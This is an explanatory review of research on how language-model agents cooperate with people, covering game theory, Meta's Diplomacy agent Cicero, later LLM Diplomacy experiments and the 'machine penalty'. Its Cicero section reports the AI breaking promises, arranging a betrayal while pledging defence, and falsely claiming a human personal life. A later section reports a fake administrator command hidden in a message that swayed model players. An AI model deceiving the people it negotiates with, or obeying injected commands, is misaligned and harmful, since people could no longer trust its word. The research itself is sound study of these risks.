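# How language-model agents cooperate with people in conversation

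## What cooperation means and how conversation changed its study

Research on cooperation between people and artificial agents draws on computer science, economics and psychology. Researchers study whether a program can act with others so that everyone involved ends up better off, including when their interests partly clash. For a long time, these programs moved pieces on a board, gathered objects in a simulated world or chose between two buttons. In the 2020s, much of the work turned to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from large amounts of text to produce and respond to ordinary language. A language-model agent is a language model set up to pursue a goal over several steps by sending messages, choosing moves or using tools. Such an agent can haggle over a price, make a promise or ask a person what they meant, so researchers can now study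 cooperation in ordinary language, the medium people mostly use for it.

### Mixed motives and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Cooperation, in the broad sense, means acting so that the parties are jointly better off. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) sorts situations by how far the parties' interests agree. Two people carrying a box into the next room have a purely common interest, while two chess players have purely opposed interests and so nothing to cooperate about. Mixed-motive situations fall between these extremes, with interests that partly agree and partly conflict. For example, a buyer and a seller both want a sale but disagree about the price.

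Most games fall between pure conflict and pure common interest. If two players have two moves each, and games are distinguished only by how each player ranks the four outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Adding a third player makes pure conflict even rarer, since two of the three can usually gain by cooperating. Yet the famous successes of game-playing AI came in chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft, which are all contests. Dafoe and colleagues also counted citations, using a rough keyword method, and found that 10–15% of the references to multi-agent work in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers were to studies of pure conflict, compared with about 2% in economics.

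A social dilemma is a mixed-motive situation in which each party gains by defecting (choosing the move that benefits itself at the others' expense), yet all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate. The standard two-player case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs below come from *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), which took them from an earlier experiment between humans. The first number in each cell goes to the player choosing the row.

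| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 30, 30 | 0, 37 |
| **Defect** | 37, 0 | 17, 17 |

Economists write these four numbers as T = 37 (the temptation to defect on a cooperator), R = 30 (the reward for mutual cooperation), P = 17 (the punishment for mutual defection) and S = 0 (the "sucker's" payoff). Any game with T > R > P > S has the same structure.

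Suppose two players meet once and choose at the same moment. If the other player cooperates, a player earns 37 points by defecting and 30 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player earns 17 points by defecting and none by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so a player who cares only about their own points will defect. If both players reason this way, each earns 17 points, 13 fewer than if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone.

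*Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (Chan, Riché and Clifton, 2023) restates the dilemma without numbers, which makes it easier to recognise in ordinary life. In this version, both parties prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, each prefers to defect whatever the other does, and when one gains by defecting, the other loses.

Both players know the payoffs and understand each other, but they have no way to bind themselves. If one player could commit to cooperating if and only if the other does, the other would get 30 by cooperating and 17 by defecting, and so would cooperate. When the same players expect to meet again, the prospect of retaliation can also make cooperation stable, though defection remains stable too.

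### What cheap talk can do

Promises made in conversation are rarely binding. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that don't bind the speaker and have no direct effect on payoffs. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that these messages still affect what everyone gets, because listeners respond to them.

Their example is a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability, while her prospective employer does not. The employer has a demanding job and an undemanding one. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can ask her. If the demanding job pays more and nobody can easily monitor her work, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, so her claim tells the employer nothing. In an intermediate case, Sally would like to exaggerate a little but not a lot, and vague claims can then be credible but precise ones are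 not. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, gives the general result that talk can convey more information when the parties' preferences are closer.

Sally's talk concerns a fact about herself. Bargainers and teammates more often talk about what they are going to do, and this kind of cheap talk is most useful when a game has more than one stable outcome. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In the version Dafoe and colleagues use, each gets 1 if both hunt the stag, a hare hunter gets 0, and someone who hunts the stag alone loses 1.2. It is stable for both to hunt stag or for both to hunt hare. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts the other will hunt hare. Saying "stag" can remove that doubt. If the listener believes it, the listener's best reply is to hunt stag, which makes stag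 the speaker's best choice too.

Theorists have disagreed about how much this proves, as Lo (2007) describes in *Language and Coordination Games*. Joseph Farrell held that a listener should believe any announcement the speaker would want to carry out once believed. Robert Aumann also required that the speaker want to be believed only when the announcement is true. The difference matters if a hunter who plans to hunt hare benefits from sending the other hunter after the stag. A hunter would then say "stag" whatever he planned to do, so the other hunter would learn nothing from hearing it.

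Talk helps less when the parties prefer different stable outcomes. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. One can announce that they will drive straight, but the other can pretend not to have heard. In standard theory, talk has no effect in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting is each player's best choice whatever anyone has said.

People do not quite behave like this. Anwar and Georgalos describe research since the 1970s in which letting a group discuss a dilemma sharply reduced defection, largely because members made commitments aloud and then kept them. Farrell and Rabin note that people lie less than game theory suggests. Conversation therefore seems to help people cooperate in two ways, by coordinating their expectations and by drawing on their reluctance to break their word. A machine may not have that reluctance.

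Even when speakers benefit from honesty, theory always permits an outcome in which listeners ignore every message and speakers have no reason to make their messages informative. Farrell and Rabin regard this as absurd for people who share a language. Such people start from the literal meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Until recently, most artificial agents had no shared language, and so no literal meaning to start from.

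### Learning to cooperate without words

The dominant method was reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more. Agents learned from scratch, without human examples, and researchers observed whether they learned to cooperate.

A group of agents that trains together tends to adapt to its own members' habits, and may perform poorly with unfamiliar partners. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test for this weakness. Melting Pot, developed mostly at the AI company DeepMind, separates the physical world of a game (the "substrate") from the agents that already inhabit it (the "background population"). The agents under test may train in the substrate for as long as their developers like. They then meet the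 background population zero-shot, meaning they have not prepared for those particular partners and do not learn during the test. Their score is the average reward they collect.

Two of the substrates show what the agents were up against:

- In *Clean Up*, agents earn reward by harvesting berries, but the berries stop growing if a nearby river gets too dirty. Everyone benefits when someone cleans the river, and whoever is cleaning is not harvesting.
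- In *Commons Harvest*, apples grow back only if a patch still has some left. One greedy agent can ruin the patch for all.

Some tests put a few strangers among a majority of familiar agents. Others put a minority of the tested agents into a population with its own conventions, which the newcomers must learn by observation. A third kind fills every place with copies of a single agent to show what would happen if everyone behaved that way. Surprisingly, agents trained to maximise the group's total reward were often less robust among strangers than agents trained to maximise their own reward.

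In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) enlarged the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 test scenarios, most of them mixed-motive, and trained each baseline agent for a billion steps. They wanted the research to lead to agents compatible with humans, and proposed measuring what the background population gains or loses as a hint of how trained agents might affect people.

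It could only be a hint, since the background players were programs too. What an agent learned in one substrate also did not transfer to another, because the available observations and actions could differ. Leibo and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that communication and language formed the largest area of existing research they had left out. An agent in *Clean Up*, for example, could choose whether to clean the river but could not offer to take turns.

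### The Cooperative AI agenda and its warning

Two of the Melting Pot researchers, Joel Leibo and Thore Graepel, had also worked on the paper by Dafoe and colleagues, which tried to make cooperation its own research field, called Cooperative AI. The paper names four capabilities. *Understanding* means taking into account the consequences of actions, how others are likely to behave, and the beliefs and preferences behind their behaviour. *Communication* covers sharing information and intentions, and coping with possible deception. *Commitment* is the ability to make credible promises or threats. *Institutions* are norms and rules, such as driving on one side of the road or contract law.

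Understanding, communication, commitment and institutions correspond to different ways cooperation fails. A hunter who does not know that the other prefers stag has a problem of understanding, and two hunters who both prefer it but cannot coordinate have a problem of communication. Players in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma need commitment. Individuals can rarely produce it by themselves, so they usually need an institution, such as a court or a reputation system, to supply it.

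Dafoe and colleagues devote a section to how cooperation could cause harm. It benefits those who take part but may hurt outsiders. Companies that coordinate their prices, for example, cooperate at their customers' expense, and pricing algorithms might do the same without any explicit agreement. The skills that help agents cooperate also help them deceive and coerce. To communicate well in a mixed-motive situation, an agent must send messages that others take as honest and notice when others are lying, and a swindler needs the same skills. An agent that can make its promises credible can also use that ability to make threats.

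They nonetheless expect that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill will do more good than harm. Improvements in coercion tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both take lessons, whereas improvements in cooperation add up. They offer this as a hypothesis, and it depends heavily on the gains being widely shared. If one party to a negotiation has a much more capable agent than the other, there is little reason to expect improvements in coercion to cancel out.

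### A machine with a fixed set of phrases

The most direct early evidence that talk could help machines cooperate with people came from Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*. They began without any talk, comparing 25 algorithms across a large range of repeated two-player games. The best of them, S++, quickly learned to cooperate with copies of itself. Paired with people in four games, it reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds. (People playing each other did not cooperate consistently either.)

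The researchers then gave S++ a way to talk and named the result S#. The algorithm uses a description of the game to compute a set of candidate strategies, each with its own behaviour and messages. It discards strategies that seem unable to reach the average payoff it has learned to expect. It favours remaining strategies that fit the partner's latest proposal, follows one of them for several rounds, and then revises its expectations. At the start of each round, both sides could send messages from a predetermined list, including proposals, praise and threats. S#'s messages described the strategy it was actually following.

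In the final study, 66 volunteers played three repeated games, among them Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, against each other and against S#. Being able to exchange messages roughly doubled the proportion of rounds with mutual cooperation, both for pairs of people and for mixed pairs. Two copies of S# cooperated more often than either kind of pair. Crandall and colleagues attribute much of that advantage to two human habits. Many people abandoned cooperation after it was established, which nearly always left them worse off, and a sizable share broke some of their verbal commitments. S# typically did what it had proposed. The researchers estimate that pairs of people who had done the same would have cooperated nearly as often as two copies of S#.

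The doubling is a large effect for such a small vocabulary, and it depended on the talk. A later paper, *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, stresses that S# often fails to establish cooperation with people when it cannot speak to them. The experiment's interface hid who the partner was, and many participants could not tell S# from a person, so the experiment does not show whether people would have trusted the same phrases from a partner they knew was a machine. It also tested only two players at a time, in games whose payoffs both could see.

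### From simulated worlds to human settings

Language models removed the limit on vocabulary, but when a situation is described in ordinary words, it is no longer obvious which game the parties are playing. Chan and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked paid writers and a language model to produce everyday stories with the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma. After checking the stories, they kept 58% of the human ones, many of which needed editing, and 34% of the model's. They then used the stories to question models from the GPT-3 family. Among the models trained to follow instructions, the larger ones tended to pick options that could be regarded as cooperative. However, the models only answered questions about imaginary people and did not interact with anyone.

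Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe how the field's aim changed. Researchers first looked for cooperation and norms to emerge in agents that started from nothing. As language models became better at understanding and talking with humans, researchers became more interested in agents that show cooperative intelligence "when embedded in human contexts". Smith and colleagues define cooperative intelligence as the ability to find and achieve mutual gains across many environments and with many partners. They kept Melting Pot's requirement that agents deal with unfamiliar partners, and applied it in a contest among language-model agents.

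The move from reinforcement-learning agents to language models changes what counts as a good result. A reinforcement-learning agent that stopped overharvesting apples was interesting because nobody had taught it restraint. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of human writing about fairness, bargaining and keeping one's word, so it is less surprising when it proposes a fair split. It matters more whether the model then acts fairly and how well the people it deals with do as a result.

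What cooperation means depends on the agent's role. Anwar and Georgalos note that chatbots already serve as negotiation counterparts, customer-service representatives and collaborative assistants. It helps to distinguish four roles because the conflict of interest arises in a different place in each.

An agent is a **counterpart** when a person plays or bargains with it and it has its own interests to pursue. Examples are the program Cicero in the board game Diplomacy and a chatbot in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Researchers can study whether the person and the agent reach an agreement, whether each keeps it, and whether either exploits the other.

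A **representative** acts for a person, its principal, in dealings with others, for instance by selling something on the principal's behalf. Dafoe and colleagues call the relation between a principal and an agent "vertical" and the relation between several principals "horizontal". A representative has to manage both. It can misunderstand what its principal wants, or understand and still get a bad price, and a principal who was not in the conversation may never find out.

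A **mediator** helps several people find something they can agree on, without taking sides. The Habermas Machine, for example, does this by drafting statements for groups with differing opinions. A mediator succeeds when the group as a whole is better off, which raises the awkward question of how much weight to give each member's view.

An agent acting as a **co-worker** shares a task with a person, such as writing a document. Their interests mostly coincide, so neither has much reason to defect. The difficulty is that people often cannot say exactly what they want at the start, so the agent has to find out without wasting their time.

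The same agent can hold two of these roles at once. A program that sells a used piano for its owner is the owner's representative and the buyer's counterpart, and the better it bargains for the owner, the more the buyer may pay.

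## Cicero: negotiating with people in the game of Diplomacy

The program S# chose its messages from a list and dealt with one partner at a time. In 2022 a team at Meta, the company behind Facebook, presented Cicero, a program that wrote its own messages and negotiated with six people at once. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes how they built Cicero and entered it in an online league. It was the first artificial agent to reach human level in Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances.

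### The game

In Diplomacy, seven players each run a European power just before the First World War. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres. The more centres a player holds, the more armies and fleets they can keep. A player who takes 18 centres wins outright.

A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, including another player's. When two sides contest a region with equal support, usually neither moves. Players therefore make little progress alone and have to ask others for help.

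Most turns start with private conversations between pairs of players, who can discuss planned orders, alliances or whether to trust a third player. Then everyone submits orders at the same time. Agreements are not binding, so an ally who promised support may order an attack instead, and the victim finds out only when the orders take effect.

The league stopped each game after the fictional year 1908. If nobody had won by then, the players split the score in proportion to the square of the number of supply centres each held, so a player with ten centres earned four times as much as a player with five. With seven players, the average share is 14.3%.

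### Predicting and planning

Meta's researchers had already found that self-play, which can make programs unbeatable at chess and Go, does not do the same for Diplomacy. One algorithm trained by playing against itself was superhuman in two-player versions of the game but did badly in games with several people, because its habits made no sense to potential human allies.

Cicero's team started with records of 125,261 games played by people on the website webDiplomacy. Of these games, 40,408 included conversations, with almost 13 million messages in total. The team used the records to train a model to predict a person's orders from the board and the conversation so far. A model trained only to imitate people proved brittle, partly because it can pick up accidental connections between what people say and what they do.

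A planning algorithm called piKL corrected the predictions. It assumes that each player *i* wants a high score but also tends to play as humans usually do, and so tries to maximise

Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ · KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here πᵢ is the player's policy (a probability for each possible set of orders), π₋ᵢ is everyone else's policies, and uᵢ is the player's expected score. τᵢ is the human-like policy that the imitation model predicts. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when πᵢ and τᵢ are identical and grows as they differ more. λ sets the size of the penalty for that difference.

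If the other players' policies stay fixed, the best policy gives each action *a* a probability proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ), where τ(a) is the action's probability under the imitation model and Q(a) is its expected score. Suppose the imitation model gives England an 80% chance of keeping a truce, which has an expected score of 0.10, and a 20% chance of attacking, which has an expected score of 0.15. With λ = 1, the chance of an attack rises only to 21%. With λ = 0.05 it rises to 40%, and with λ = 0.01 to 97%. Cicero repeated this calculation for the players in turn, each time against the average of the earlier policies. It also used a range of λ values to account for both people who follow habit and people who play strictly to win.

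Conversation affects the forecast through the imitation model, τ. If England writes that it will retreat, τ assigns a higher probability to a retreat. Cicero has no separate lie detector for incoming messages, but if England would gain a lot by breaking its word, the expected-score term shifts the forecast back towards an attack. Cicero forecasts each opponent's moves from its own conversation with that opponent, because the target of a joint attack cannot read the attackers' messages.

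The expected scores came from a network that learned through self-play, with a similar penalty to keep it close to human play. These games contained no conversations, because simulating them would have taken too much computation. Finally, Cicero chose the orders with the best expected score given its forecasts, with a small adjustment in favour of orders that a person might give after the same conversation. Here λ was only 0.003, so Cicero could depart from human habits more freely than it expected others to.

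### From planned moves to messages

Cicero's language model had 2.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. If it had been trained only on old messages, it would have talked like a typical player, regardless of the actions the planner had chosen. The team therefore attached an "intent" to each message, meaning a set of planned actions for the sender and the recipient. For example, an intent in which Italy moves into Bulgaria with Austria's support leads to a message asking Austria for that support.

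The records of human games did not include the intent behind each message, so another model had to infer it by predicting what the two players would do if the conversation ended with that message. Lying makes this method less reliable because a liar's orders do not match their messages. The team therefore removed the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive, judging this by how likely a message such as "you lied to me last turn" would be on the following turn (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022, *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*).

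During play, the planner supplied the intents. Each intent paired the action Cicero currently planned to take with a move for the recipient. From the moves the recipient might plausibly make or would benefit from, the planner picked the one that was best for Cicero.

Every candidate message then went through several filters:

- Sixteen classifiers looked for nonsense, such as contradictions or wrong place names. In tournament games they rejected 53% of candidates.
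- Another check removed messages that made Cicero's planned action seem less likely. In a small test, it caught 65% of the messages that did not match the plan.
- When the choice of message mattered a lot, Cicero compared eight candidates by how the recipient would probably respond, and dropped the three that were worst for its own score. This was meant to stop it from warning players that it was about to attack them.

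Expert players rated the unfiltered messages in 126 situations. They found 93% of Cicero's messages consistent with its plan, compared with 76% for a language model that saw only the conversation. They rated 37% of Cicero's messages as notably high quality, compared with 21% of the other model's.

### One negotiation, three replies

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the system with an example in which Cicero, playing France, is fighting England. Both would be better off if they stopped. Cicero proposes a truce that would let England concentrate on Russia and France on Italy, and the researchers compare three possible replies from England.

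In the first, England agrees to leave the English Channel if the French fleet returns to the North Atlantic. Cicero now estimates an 85% chance that England will withdraw. It pulls back its fleet as agreed and starts moving its armies away from the coast. It would base its next message to England on this new plan, and the filters would tend to reject a draft that contradicted it.

In the second, England replies that it cannot trust France after fighting it all game. Cicero estimates about a 90% chance of an attack, keeps its armies on the coast and sends its fleet against Edinburgh.

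In the third case, England accepts, but only if France also moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland. Because this would leave France too exposed, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies where they can defend the coast. Another player can therefore change Cicero's plans with a friendly message, but cannot easily talk it into a bad move.

### The online league

Cicero played 40 games against 82 people between August and October 2022, with five minutes for each round of negotiation. It averaged 25.8% of the score, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

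Comparing Cicero's score with its opponents' slightly overstates how well it did, because the scores in each game add up to 100% and any gain by Cicero lowered the average of the other six players. Its score was about 1.8 times the 14.3% that an average player gets, which is still a strong result. However, the researchers suspect that the time pressure helped hide Cicero's mistakes, and that slower games with more detailed negotiation would be harder.

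Nobody told the players that Cicero was in their games, although webDiplomacy tells its users that it takes part in AI research. Brown and colleagues wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human, and they worried that people would treat a known machine differently. In earlier experiments without conversation, some players had tried to identify the agent so they could attack it. The team revealed Cicero's identity after the experiments and asked for consent before publishing conversations. One player had voiced a suspicion in a chat after a game, but no message during play suggested that anyone had noticed.

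### The dispute over honesty

The designers wrote that Cicero was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, a member of the team, said it would "never intentionally backstab". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined the game transcripts and disagreed. In their view, an honest commitment is one that the speaker means when making it and then keeps. They give examples of Cicero failing to meet both conditions.

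In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany that Germany would invade the North Sea. It then told England it would help defend the North Sea, and reported to Germany that England believed this. In the same game, it agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When the human player asked why, Cicero said it had expected Russia to attack first.

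Cicero can send a sincere message and still betray the player who received it. It recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and it submits the latest plan at the end of the turn. Suppose Cicero plans to stay out of the English Channel and tells England so. Germany then offers to join an attack on England, and the attack now has the higher expected score, so Cicero switches to it. No rule requires Cicero to keep its word or tell England about the change, and the filter against revealing attacks makes a warning less likely.

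Cicero's earlier messages had some influence on its actions, because the imitation model used them to predict what a person would do next, but the influence was weak. With λ at 0.003, an action that people would be 100 times less likely to take lost only about 0.014 when Cicero compared actions, or 1.4 percentage points of the final score. Cicero would still favor a betrayal that gained more than that. The imitation model had also learned from Diplomacy players, who often break promises.

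Even less planning supported Cicero's promises about later turns. The planner chose Cicero's intended action only for the current turn, and a model filled in later turns with the sort of plan that people's messages usually imply. When Cicero agreed to a lasting alliance, it had not worked out whether it would keep the agreement.

The North Sea case is harder to excuse as a change of plan because, as Park and colleagues point out, Cicero approached England only after arranging the attack with Germany. *we need to talk about cicero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the plan could technically have changed after every message, but calls this an absurd way to think about deception. Technical faults could also have contributed. The check for messages that contradicted the plan missed about a third of them in testing. To answer quickly, the team also ran each player's conversation on a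 separate machine that worked independently, so England and Germany may have received messages based on different plans. Nobody has shown that this happened, and the effect on England would have been the same.

Park and colleagues also cite a message in which Cicero blamed a ten-minute outage on a phone call with its girlfriend. Cicero was probably imitating human players rather than acting strategically. Brown and colleagues had noticed that the language model made up details about its personal life, because players often chat about theirs. They blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce the problem. The message was still false, and it gave the other player a reason to think Cicero was human.

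"Largely honest" is a claim about how often Cicero was honest, but Park and colleagues picked out individual cases and did not calculate a rate. The cases do show that people could not rely on Cicero's promises. Cicero's design supports only the much narrower claim that a message usually matched its plan for the current turn when the message was sent.

### Negotiation or tactics?

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how often Cicero broke its word and whether negotiation contributed to its victories at all. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people recruited from Diplomacy forums and copies of Cicero playing the remaining seats. This time, the participants knew they would face a machine. Before each round of talks, they entered their planned moves. They also marked which of their own messages were lies and which incoming messages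 they suspected were lies.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 59% of the seats, so it would have won about 14 if every seat had been equally likely to win. People usually recognised it by the end, more often if they had played it before.

The researchers measured persuasion by looking for suggestions that the recipient had not planned to follow but then did. They also used software to find messages in which the sender committed to a move but left it out of the final orders.

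| Sender and recipient | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

People were about twice as successful as Cicero at persuading other people. But the participants knew about Cicero and could often identify it, so distrust may explain part of the gap. They also said that about 5% of their messages to Cicero were lies, compared with 2% of their messages to each other.

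On these figures, Cicero broke its word less often than people did. However, when the software that flagged broken commitments was tested, only about half of those it flagged were real, and it missed 29% of the real ones. It also looked only for specific moves, so it could miss the betrayal of a general alliance, the subject of some complaints against Cicero. Participants, by contrast, suspected that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people. Their suspicions are poor evidence, because they caught only five of the 45 lies that other people told them.

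In a separate experiment, Cicero played 180 games against copies of itself. Three of the seven copies could send messages, which were either ordinary language, limited to game actions, or random messages from old games. The better of the first two gained 0.2 supply centres over random messages, an effect indistinguishable from zero. By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centres.

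This is good evidence that Cicero's strength came mainly from tactics. It does not prove that Cicero could have beaten people without talking to them, because Wongkamjan and colleagues did not remove its messages in the games with humans. The other six players might ally against someone who ignored them.

Diplodocus, Meta's program for playing Diplomacy without talk, also shows how much planning could achieve. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects the views of expert players, Diplodocus often gave up areas that people would consider vital and pushed into ones that were easier to defend. One expert thought experienced players could improve their average results by copying this, but hated the idea of risking a good game on it.

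### General-purpose models

Cicero could only play Diplomacy. Later researchers have mostly asked how well a general-purpose language model can play without special training. For *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that describes the board in text, lists the legal moves and lets any model negotiate. They tested each model as France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Larger models generally did better, with OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese model Kimi-K2 at the top. The models still had trouble following the rules, and the game rejected 6–14% of their orders as invalid.

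Performance also depended heavily on instructions. Small models tended not to move their units. When the researchers told Devstral-Small to play aggressively, it won nine out of ten games as France, up from three.

Negotiation did not clearly help o3, the best player. It beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points on the researchers' scale without negotiation but by only 0.65 points with it, a gap that could easily have been due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 kept good relations with its neighbours and then hesitated to take their territory. If so, its cooperation lowered its score, because the game rewards conquest.

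Another experiment tested persuasion by putting a model in charge of Turkey when every other player considered Turkey an enemy. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. A fake administrator command hidden in a message shifted allegiances more than twice as far as the best ordinary method. All the targets were copies of one small model, Mistral-Small, so people may respond quite differently.

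AI judges found that four of the models broke between 35% and 51% of their promises. These figures are not comparable with Cicero's 0.76%, which is a share of all messages rather than of promises. Some of the failures were probably due to incompetence, since the models most often broke promises to support or join an attack, and they frequently got support orders wrong.

In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) compare how models and people negotiate. They sorted messages from human games into eight tactics, such as building rapport, apologising and discussing specific moves. Players who used any of these tactics tended to gain more supply centres in the same year, and discussing moves was most strongly linked to gains. This does not show that the tactics caused the gains, since a player with good prospects may also find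 more people to talk to.

The researchers then asked three fairly small models to write replies in 1,000 situations from these games. The models' mix of tactics differed from people's, and they were particularly poor at matching how people reassure others and share personal thoughts. Further training on messages from successful human players reduced these differences. Li and colleagues did not test whether the retrained models won more games.

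In *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), seven copies of a much stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, play a version of Diplomacy set in China's Warring States period, each with a character drawn from historical and philosophical texts. As in the tournament run by Duffy and colleagues, all the players are models, so neither experiment shows whether a general-purpose model would match Cicero's results against people, or whether people would trust it as an ally.

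## The machine penalty: whether people cooperate less with an AI partner

Cicero's designers had good reason to worry that people would treat a known machine differently. In many experiments, people cooperated less with a partner they believed was a machine than with one they believed was human. Researchers call this difference the machine penalty. If 49% of people cooperate with a human stranger and 36% cooperate with an AI in the same game, the penalty is 13 percentage points.

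### Exploiting a cooperative machine

Signs of the penalty appeared well before chatbots. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* describes earlier work in which people were more likely to lie and cheat when they thought they were dealing with a machine. Brain-imaging studies also suggest that people respond differently to machines. In one study, reviewed in *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, a region involved in working out other people's intentions became active when participants played rock-paper-scissors against a human, but not when they played a machine that followed a known procedure.

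People may cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to act selfishly and defect to protect themselves, or because they expect it to cooperate and see a chance to take advantage. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, distinguished between these explanations by asking participants to predict their partner's choice as well as make their own. Each participant played a game once, without talking, against an anonymous person or an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI's developers wanted it to reason much as humans do, and its choices imitated human ones.

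The games included the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, the Stag Hunt and the Trust game. In the Trust game, the first player can end the game at once, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can then give each player 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing.

| Game | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
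|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

People's expectations of cooperation did not differ significantly between human and AI partners, so distrust does not explain these results well. The penalty was largest for the second player in the Trust game, who had no reason for distrust because the first player had already cooperated. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, among people who expected their partner to cooperate, 71% cooperated with a human and 54% with an AI.

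The Stag Hunt tested a third explanation, that people simply want to beat machines. In this game, a player who defects against a cooperator outscores the partner but earns 50 points instead of the 100 that cooperating would have earned. The difference in cooperation with human and AI partners was small and not significant, which suggests that people mainly exploited the AI when they gained from it. They also reported feeling guilty about exploiting humans but not about exploiting AI.

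The Trust result is very strong. The penalties in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken are less certain because they were statistically significant in one-sided tests but would have narrowly missed the usual threshold in two-sided tests.

Ophelia Deroy, the study's senior author, warned that people will take advantage of a robot if they realise it will cooperate whatever they do (*Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, an announcement from LMU, the team's university in Munich). For example, drivers who never let a self-driving car join the traffic would each save a few seconds, but the self-driving cars would back up on the side roads.

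Exploiting a program in a laboratory isn't obviously wrong, though, because nobody may lose by it. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reviewed the instructions of more than 160 studies and found that they differed drastically in what happened to the machine's winnings and in what participants knew about this. In the paper's own experiment with 1,198 people, participants were substantially more considerate towards a machine when they knew that a human would receive its earnings. Some of the penalty in other studies may therefore be a reasonable response to a situation in which no human loses.

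### Selfish, cooperative and fair agents

Karpus and colleagues studied partners that could not speak. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, tested whether a language-model agent could overcome the penalty by talking with people, and whether its character mattered. An earlier version, *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), includes the full instructions and more detailed results.

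In the pre-registered experiment, 1,152 students in three Chinese cities played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player earned 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 80 and the cooperator 10. Before choosing, each side sent two messages in its own words. Players knew they had a new partner in every round, so they could not build a relationship or retaliate against a partner who had defected.

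The agents all used GPT-4, one of the strongest models when the researchers planned the study. They differed only in a short description of their character:

- The *selfish* agent cared only about its own payoff.
- The *cooperative* agent tried to maximise both players' payoffs and cared about its partner's feelings.
- The *fair* agent tried to maximise its own payoff but also valued fairness and its partner's payoff, though less than its own.

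The agents had no instructions to cooperate or defect, or to keep or break agreements. Half the students knew whether they faced "humans" or "intelligent machines", while the rest knew only that their partners could be either. The table gives the results for the half who knew which they faced.

| Partner | Human cooperation, compared with human pairs | Rounds with an agreement to cooperate | Agreements the person broke | Agreements the partner broke |
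|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | 75.5% | 45.2% | 45.2% |
| Fair agent | 3.8 points lower (not significant) | 87.5% | 56.8% | 9.6% |
| Cooperative agent | 16.9 points lower | 81.1% | 68.2% | 0% |
| Selfish agent | 26.5 points lower | 79.7% | 79.2% | 71.7% |

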